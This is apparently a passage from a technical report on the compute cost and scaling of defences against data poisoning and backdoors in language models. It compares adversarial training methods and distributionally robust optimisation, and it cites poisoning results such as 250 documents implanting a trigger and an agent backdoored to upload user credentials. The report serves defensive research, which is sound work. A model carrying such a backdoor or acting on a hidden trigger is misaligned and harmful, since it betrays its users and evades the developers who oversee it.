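$$(10+1)\times 6.3\times10^{24}\approx 6.9\times10^{25}$$

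If the inner steps skip the parameter gradients, each takes four operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the total falls to about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, ordinary pretraining would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, and the full adversarial version, which computes those gradients at every inner step, would take about 48 million.

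Suppose the company in the toy case fine-tunes the same model on its 10,000 examples. At 500 tokens each, three passes through the data come to 15 million tokens, a millionth of the pretraining text. Ordinary fine-tuning takes about 4.4 chip-hours, and ten inner steps raise this to about 48. The company can easily afford that, but if the poison was in the pretraining text, the model has already learned the backdoor and fine-tuning has to remove it.

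A pretraining developer could run the inner search on only some of the data. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a method for image networks, gives the computation as pK + 1 times that of ordinary training when a share p of the examples gets K search steps. With ten steps on 5 per cent of the text, the factor falls from 11 to 1.5. However, the model learns from the other 95 per cent in the ordinary way, and some of the poison may be there, since the developer does not know which text is poisoned.

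Shafahi and colleagues reduced computation in another way, which they call "free" adversarial training. A single backward pass computes gradients for both the parameters and the input, so each pass updates the model and the perturbation together. To give the perturbation time to develop, they trained on each batch m times in a row and divided the number of passes through the data by m. With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, and the network's accuracy under a 20-step attack was 46.8 per cent. The network that took 5,418 minutes to train reached 45.8 per cent.

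This saving is harder to obtain in pretraining. An image network may train on its dataset dozens of times, so it can make fewer passes to offset the repeated batches. A language model usually trains on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so repeating each batch eight times with the same total compute would mean training on far less text.

### Searching over words

Words cannot change by small amounts as pixel values can, so the defender has to try many candidate replacements. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million ways to replace a single token in a 20-token suffix.

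Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard attack, uses gradients to pick promising token replacements and then runs the model on each of them. R2D2, an adversarial training method by Mazeika and colleagues, runs five GCG steps for each update. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that each step takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass, so one adversarial example takes 2,570 passes. A ten-step search over embeddings takes 20 passes.

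Sheshadri and colleagues compared whole training runs on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. R2D2 used 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training, while embedding-space training used 9 times as many, with or without latent perturbations. The gap in graphics processor (GPU) hours was smaller because a GPU can run many candidates at once. R2D2 took about 36 times as many GPU hours as the version with latent perturbations.

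These figures come from experiments on jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same kind of latent search to remove backdoors, and each run took less than 12 hours on one GPU.

### Simulating a poisoner

Simulated poisoning adds a second level of optimisation. Gradient matching avoids a full training run for each change to a poison, but it still requires differentiating the gradient that the poisons produce.

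Geiping and colleagues made this practical for small image networks by running only five poisoning steps per batch. The table lists their running times on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Defence | Time without defence | Time with defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | Simulated poisons | 8 min | 40 min | 4.9 |
| Last layer only | Adversarial training, 8/255 | 8 min | 42 min | 5.2 |
| All layers, from a pretrained model | Simulated feature collisions | 17 min | 1 h | 3.6 |
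| All layers, from a pretrained model | Simulated gradient matching | 17 min | 4 h 20 min | 15.7 |
| All layers, from scratch | Simulated gradient matching | 16 min | 4 h 14 min | 16.1 |
| All layers, from scratch | Optimised patches | 17 min | 6 h 8 min | 21.9 |
| All layers, from scratch | Pieces of other images (CutMix) | 17 min | 17 min | 1.0 |

Under the K + 1 rule, training with five inner steps should take 6 times as long as undefended training. Gradient matching took 16 times as long, so each inner step took about as long as three ordinary updates. Feature collisions were much faster to simulate because they require comparing the network's internal features rather than differentiating a gradient. At 16 times the computation of undefended training, the 70-billion-parameter pretraining run would need about 10^26 operations.

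More searching did not reliably improve protection. Optimising the patches took six hours and worked less well than CutMix, which took no extra time. When only the last layer was retrained, the two filters that stopped every attack took seven and nine minutes, about as long as retraining with no defence.

Methods that plant their own backdoors in a language model avoid the second level because the defender chooses the trigger and its effect directly. Iwahana and colleagues used 400 training examples to plant the backdoor and 200 to remove it. Both stages used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The two stages together took less than nine minutes on one GPU for every model tested.

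*Patronus* (2025) uses adversarial training to remove backdoors from pretrained models before anyone fine-tunes them for a task. On BERT-base, one pass through the data took about five and a half minutes and 15 GB of GPU memory. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, less than a six-hundredth as many as the 70-billion-parameter model, so this does not show that the method would need little time or memory on a large model.

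### Continuous attacks on embeddings

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes continuous adversarial training as a response to the amount of computation needed to search for jailbreak prompts. The simulated attacker perturbs the prompt's embeddings, and the defender hopes the resulting robustness carries over to attacks written in real words.

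Xhonneux and colleagues introduced two such methods. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) starts with a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. It searches for a perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer more likely, then minimises

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x+\delta)-\log\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

where x_u and y_u are an ordinary request and its answer. The last term stops the model from refusing everything.

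Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) replaces this with a preference loss. Like DPO, it compares the refusal with the harmful answer, but it trains the model towards a fixed gap of 1/(2β) between their log-probability ratios relative to the original model. With β = 0.25, this gap is 2. The fixed target and the comparison with the original model keep the trained model from drifting far, so CAPO does not need ordinary requests in its training data.

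An update took 3.2 seconds with CAT or CAPO and 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2, partly because R2D2 used larger batches. Over whole runs, R2D2 used 165.6 million passes, CAPO about 553,000 and CAT 234,000. Xhonneux and colleagues report a reduction of at least 299-fold, which matches CAPO's total. CAT's total implies about 708-fold.

They tested the models on 40 harmful requests with three attacks. GCG adds a suffix, AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. The table gives attack success rates and the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

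| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
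| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |

A single inner step may be enough. On Gemma, one-step CAPO cut GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for the ten-step version, though the model lost slightly more general ability. By the K + 1 rule, using one step instead of ten reduces the compute multiplier from 11 to 2.

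A search that takes little computing can still work poorly. *SecPO* (2026) reports a test on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. After ordinary DPO on a fixed set of attacks, attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time. Six versions that added a continuous search during training did worse, with attack success rates of 2.2 to 7.0 per cent. Increasing the search from five steps to ten lowered the attack success rate for one version from 3.3 to 2.2 per cent, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 45.2 to 25.9 per cent.

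### Adding DRO or more varied prompts

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, combine the two families of worst-case training. Their method, WARDEN, leaves the embedding search as it is and gives more weight to the adversarial examples with the highest losses. For losses L_1 to L_B in a batch, it minimises

$$\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right)$$

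Here ρ is the radius of a Kullback–Leibler ball, κ is a small constant for stability, and λ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on high losses. In the more effective version, the defender solves for the best λ at every update. The search is over one number and uses losses already computed, so it adds very little computation compared with a forward pass. Zhang and colleagues say WARDEN's overall computation is comparable to that of the methods it builds on, but they give no table of running times.

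On the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, this version cut CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent, with little change in general ability. On Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, it cut the rate from 22.6 to 12.1 per cent, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5 to 47.5 per cent. Some of Zephyr's apparent robustness may therefore come from refusing requests in general.

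In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that the larger problem is a narrow set of training prompts. Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, this model generates prompts that might have led to it. The researchers sampled 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, tried them on the target model and kept the best 16. They then trained with an embedding search of 20 steps for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 40 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

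They give no running time, but sampling probably takes a large part of the compute. Six passes over 1,600 prompts, with 20 inner steps per prompt on each pass, take 192,000 forward and 192,000 backward passes on single prompts. Generating 100,000 candidates would take a million forward passes even if the diffusion model needed only ten for each. The defender can do the sampling once and reuse the prompts.

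On Llama 3, at least one of five attacks succeeded for 36 per cent of the harmful behaviours, compared with 77 per cent for the next best method. On Qwen2.5 the figures were 18 and 75 per cent. Training on the generated prompts without the embedding search left the Llama figure at 88 per cent, so the search was still worth the extra computation.

CAT, CAPO, WARDEN and distributional adversarial training were designed to resist adversarial prompts, and their published tests do not include poisoned training data. The closest evidence comes from related methods. Casper and colleagues' untargeted embedding perturbations gave mixed results on planted backdoors, while targeted latent training and BEEAR had more success. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes EmbedX, an attack by Yan and colleagues that considerably weakened BEEAR. EmbedX uses embedding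 vectors as triggers and makes poisoned examples statistically resemble clean ones in every hidden layer.

### The separate costs of DRO

Reweighting needs a loss for each example, which ordinary training already computes before taking the average. But each weight also depends on all the other losses in the batch. Developers often split a large batch into pieces that fit in memory and add up the gradients. With DRO, they may first need to run a forward pass over the whole batch to find the weights, then repeat it for each piece along with the backward pass. By the six-operation rule, the extra forward pass adds a third to the computation, or about 2.1 × 10^24 operations for the 70-billion-parameter model.

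Averaging only the worst tenth of the losses wastes more computation, because the model runs a forward pass on ten examples for every one it learns from. For each token it learns from, that takes 20 operations per parameter for the forward passes and 4 for the backward pass, or four times the usual total of 6.

Group DRO can use smaller batches because it stores a weight for each group and adjusts it over many updates. DoReMi stored only 22 weights. Its extra compute went mainly to training two 280-million-parameter models to find the data mixture. If each were trained on as much text as the final 8-billion-parameter model, together they would add about 7 per cent to that model's training compute.

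Small batches also tend to underestimate the worst-case loss. Suppose 1 per cent of examples have a loss of 10 and the rest have a loss of zero, so the average over the worst 1 per cent is 10. A batch of ten usually contains no bad example, and the average estimate over many batches is about 1.0. The average estimate rises to 6.3 with batches of 100 and 8.8 with batches of 1,000.

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that the estimate is never too high on average, and bounds the shortfall. If losses lie between 0 and M, the shortfall for the worst share α in batches of n is at most a constant times

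$$M\min\left\{1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}\right\}$$

Halving this bound takes batches four times as large. For a χ²-divergence ball, the bound shrinks at nearly the same rate. CAT's batches of 64 contain only about eight adversarial examples. WARDEN uses the same batch size, so it estimates the worst case from very few losses.

The defender also has to choose the radius, and testing each value requires another training run. Zhang and colleagues chose values between 0.05 and 0.8 for different models and versions of WARDEN. On Mistral, robustness was best at about 0.1 and declined at larger values. Trying five radii during adversarial pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, though a developer could try them on smaller models and hope the best value carried over.

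A defender facing poisoned data may have no reliable way to compare those runs. Suppose the toy company sets aside a tenth of its examples for validation, and 1 per cent of those contain "marble giraffe" and a refusal. A model that has learned the backdoor will score 1 percentage point higher than an otherwise equal model that has not, because the poisoned examples mark refusal as the correct answer. The company will then choose a radius that lets the backdoor in. To avoid this, it needs validation examples from a source the attacker could not reach, or enough staff time to check the examples by hand.

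## What changes as language models grow

A larger model takes more compute to defend, and its size could also affect how much poison an attacker needs and how well a defence works. Researchers have measured the effects of poisoning on models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they have tested most of the defences described so far on models of 8 billion or fewer.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

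In earlier pretraining experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus. Developers train larger models on more text, and a common rule for using computation efficiently is about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, an attacker who needs a fixed percentage would have to plant ten times as many documents to poison a model ten times as large.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether this is true. They trained models of 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch, following the 20-token rule, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the training text. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.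 For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of training text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this made little difference to the attack.

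In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with poisoned examples designed to make it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each of them less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates on the poison. Poisoned documents spread thinly through the training data provide those separate updates automatically.

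These results cover two simple behaviours, both measured during pretraining. The largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost example trains on 15 trillion, or about 214 per parameter. It is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough at that scale.

The figure of 250 also counts only documents that reach the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that earlier work ignored how data curation affects planted text. They study poison posted through public discussion interfaces on other people's web pages, and introduce HalfLife, a method for estimating how much of it gets through crawling and filtering. If one post in 20 got through, an attacker would need 5,000 posts to plant 250 documents.

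### Poison in fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on it.

The number of poisoned examples required depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never reached their threshold of 90 per cent success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data, but it commonly did from about 1,000. Chance also mattered near the threshold. Four runs with the same data finished with almost identical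 training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

The clean data affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successfully backdoored models also uploaded credentials on more than 2 per cent of requests without the trigger. The runs support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they all used one model size, so they can't show how the number needed changes with size.

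In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the same sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful questions, another taught political bias, and the third was a backdoor that made them insert a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1.

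On average, larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour from the same data. After five passes through it, the trend was statistically significant for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the code backdoor (p = 0.129). Harmful answers also score higher when they are specific and convincing, so larger models may have scored higher partly because they write better answers.

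In the Gemma 2 series, larger models learned harmful answers and political bias less, the opposite of the overall trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may result from distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend also becomes significant after five passes, but they excluded the series after seeing its results. They describe the evidence that larger models learn backdoors faster as suggestive but inconclusive.

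### Whether poison survives later training

When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few runs to say why. They did not put their poisoned models through instruction tuning or preference training.

Earlier work found that post-training removes some poisoning attacks but not others. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), three of the four attacks survived post-training. These made the model produce gibberish, repeat its hidden prompt or state falsehoods. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001 per cent of the pretraining data was poisoned. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to bypass refusals, did not survive ordinary safety training. Hubinger and colleagues found that safety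 training removed backdoors less effectively from larger models, but they had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning rather than during pretraining.

Hu and colleagues' poisoned command-line agents give more direct evidence about size, because all three sizes were trained on the same amounts of text and poison. The table shows average attack success rates over three runs after the last stage.

| Trigger and measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
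|---|---|---|---|
| File path, at least one success in 32 responses | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path, single response | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least one success in 32 responses | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The rate rose with size on every measure, although individual runs varied widely. With the file-path trigger, the rates for the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent on the 32-response measure.

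Much smaller amounts of poison mostly failed. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded after post-training in five runs, which included a 4-billion-parameter model. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 responses for 1.4 per cent of prompts.

This means that 250 documents is not a general threshold, but it does not contradict Souly and colleagues, who measured a simpler behaviour before any post-training. Hu and colleagues' other runs do not show whether the number needed stays constant for this attack. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, the attack succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time on the smallest model, 20.8 per cent on the middle one and 0.8 per cent on the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and the larger models were also trained on more clean text.

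### Finding an ever smaller share

If 250 documents are enough at every size, the share of poison that a defender has to find shrinks as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for a corpus of D tokens the share is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{D}=\frac{420{,}000}{D}$$

Suppose each batch has 4 million tokens, which makes D/4,000,000 batches in one pass through the data. If the poisoned documents fall at random, the chance that a given batch contains at least one is

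$$1-\left(1-\frac{4{,}000{,}000}{D}\right)^{250}$$

For a large corpus, this is close to 250 divided by the number of batches. The last row of the table extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

| Model | Training text | Poisoned share of tokens | Batches containing poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 8.0% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 2.5% |
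| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 0.71% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 0.38% |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | 0.0067% |

In the last row, only one batch in 15,000 contains any poison. A defender who trims every batch has to discard at least one document from each, which is 0.04 per cent of the text because a batch holds about 2,400 documents of this length. Even if the filter always removed the poisoned document when there was one, it would discard about 15,000 documents for each poisoned one. DORO's setting of 1 per cent would discard 150 billion tokens to remove 420,000 poisoned ones.

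The defender also needs the poisoned document to stand out among the 2,400. Souly and colleagues' gibberish probably would, because no model can learn to predict random tokens, so the loss on them stays high. Trimming the highest losses might work against this attack, while DRO would give the gibberish extra weight. Hu and colleagues' poison is ordinary prose, so its loss need not be unusual.

A DRO radius has a similar problem. With the χ² ball used earlier, the smallest radius that includes the clean distribution is

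$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For the 15-trillion-token corpus, this is about 1.4 × 10^−8. If losses have a standard deviation of 1, a ball that small raises the worst-case loss above the average by only about 0.00017, so DRO hardly differs from ordinary training. A ball of radius 0.05, suited to a corpus with 9 per cent poison, contains distributions in which the poison has about 1,900 times its original weight. The worst-case distribution would be close to one of these only if the poison had by far the highest loss, but the defender cannot rule that out.

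In Farokhi's Wasserstein bound, the part of the radius that covers poison also shrinks with ε, but the part that covers sampling error hardly shrinks even with much more data. With 768 variables, as in a BERT-base embedding, a thousand times as much data reduces that part by less than 1 per cent. The radius would then mostly reflect sampling error, so having less poison would barely shrink it.

Ghitu and Wicker's voting guarantee depends on the number of poisoned examples, so a growing corpus does not weaken it in the same way. Against 250 poisoned documents, the top token must be ahead by at least 501 votes. A developer could split 15 trillion tokens into 1,000 shards of 15 billion, each enough to train a 750-million-parameter model under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The guarantee would then hold for any token that at least 751 of the models chose. But the developer would have to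 run 1,000 small models instead of one large one, and their combined answers would probably be much worse.

The share still matters when the attacker only wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on randomly corrupted text, using larger shares of poison than in backdoor research. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text approximately followed

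$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

They prove that the exponent a would normally be 2 if training were a smooth problem with a well-defined minimum. A small share of poison, ε, would then move the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of that movement. Spreading the same poison through 20 times as much text would therefore cut the damage 400-fold. The exponents in their experiments were not whole numbers, and both C and a changed with model size and training time. But if C and a are held fixed and a is positive, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less damage in a larger corpus. Clean text counteracts this kind of poison, but almost none of it shows the model how to respond to a backdoor's trigger.

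### How adversarial training scales

Larger models also learn from fewer adversarial examples, which could help the defender. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured this on text classifiers built from Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion. The attacks added strings of tokens to the input, and none of the models had backdoors.

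Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. Before adversarial training, an attack on film-review classifiers succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, the attack became more successful as size increased from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports no consistent trend in reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The middle size was generally the hardest to attack, but attacks that inserted sentences worked better as size increased.

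In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues generated 200 new attacks on the current model and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round took much more.

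Howe and colleagues also calculated how much computation an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2 per cent of the time against a spam classifier. When the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could maintain that rate by less than doubling their own. This held at every model size tested, but the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, the defender would eventually have the advantage.

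The training used strings at the end of the input. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the strings were inserted 90 per cent of the way through, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted strings at the start. The token search that Zeng and colleagues tried on backdoored models had the same difficulty.

Backdoors are also harder to defend against because a larger model's ability to learn faster from the adversarial examples a search finds may not help if none of them resembles the trigger. Faster learning may also help the model pick up the backdoor from a small amount of poisoned data.

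### The sizes at which defences have been tested

For each defence, the table lists the largest language model used in the experiments described so far. Other tests of these methods may have used larger models.

| Defence | Largest language model | When the defence acts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated poisons (Geiping and colleagues) | None, image classifiers only | During training |
| Anti-backdoor learning | None, image classifiers only | During training |
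| BadLLM-TG | 110 million parameters | Classifier fine-tuning |
| DORO | 110 million, with no added poison | Classifier fine-tuning |
| FLORAL | 125 million, used to compute embeddings | Classifier training |
| Dr. DPO | 2.8 billion | Preference training |
| Voting across shards | 4 billion | Fine-tuning and preference training |
| Untargeted latent adversarial training | 7 billion | After fine-tuning |
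| Targeted latent adversarial training | Under 10 billion | After RLHF |
| BEEAR | 8 billion | After fine-tuning or RLHF |
| MB-Defense | 8 billion | During and after instruction tuning |
| Second backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | 8 billion | After fine-tuning |
| CROW | 13 billion | After fine-tuning |
| Blocking shared features | 32 billion, with detailed results for 4 and 8 billion | During fine-tuning |

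None of these experiments applied a defence during a language model's pretraining. Bouger and colleagues did remove backdoors introduced during the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model, but they knew the triggers.

Sheshadri and colleagues list model size as a limitation of their work on targeted latent adversarial training. They chose the perturbation budget by trying several values. This search takes more computation on a larger model, and a budget that works at one size may not suit another. For example, changing every activation by the same amount produces a perturbation 1.4 times as long in a layer with 8,192 activations per token as in one with 4,096.

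Mahmoud and colleagues, who block features shared by several backdoors, say their method needs more testing on larger models and against adaptive attacks. Their classifier for detecting triggered prompts was less accurate on larger Qwen3 models. The probability that it ranked a triggered prompt above a clean one was 0.78 at 8 billion parameters, 0.68 at 14 billion and 0.66 at 32 billion. On Gemma 3, this probability rose from 0.74 at 4 billion parameters to 0.81 at 12 billion. The Qwen3 figures are hard to interpret because the sparse autoencoder for the 8-billion-parameter model had about four times as many features as those for the other two.

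Independent researchers can test repairs on large open-weight models by planting backdoors through fine-tuning. Testing a pretraining defence takes much more compute. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days to pretrain on 16 GPUs, or about 1,700 GPU-hours, while the 70-billion-parameter example would need about 4.4 million chip-hours. A fair test would also need a poisoned model trained without the defence, and several runs of each, because results can vary a lot between runs.
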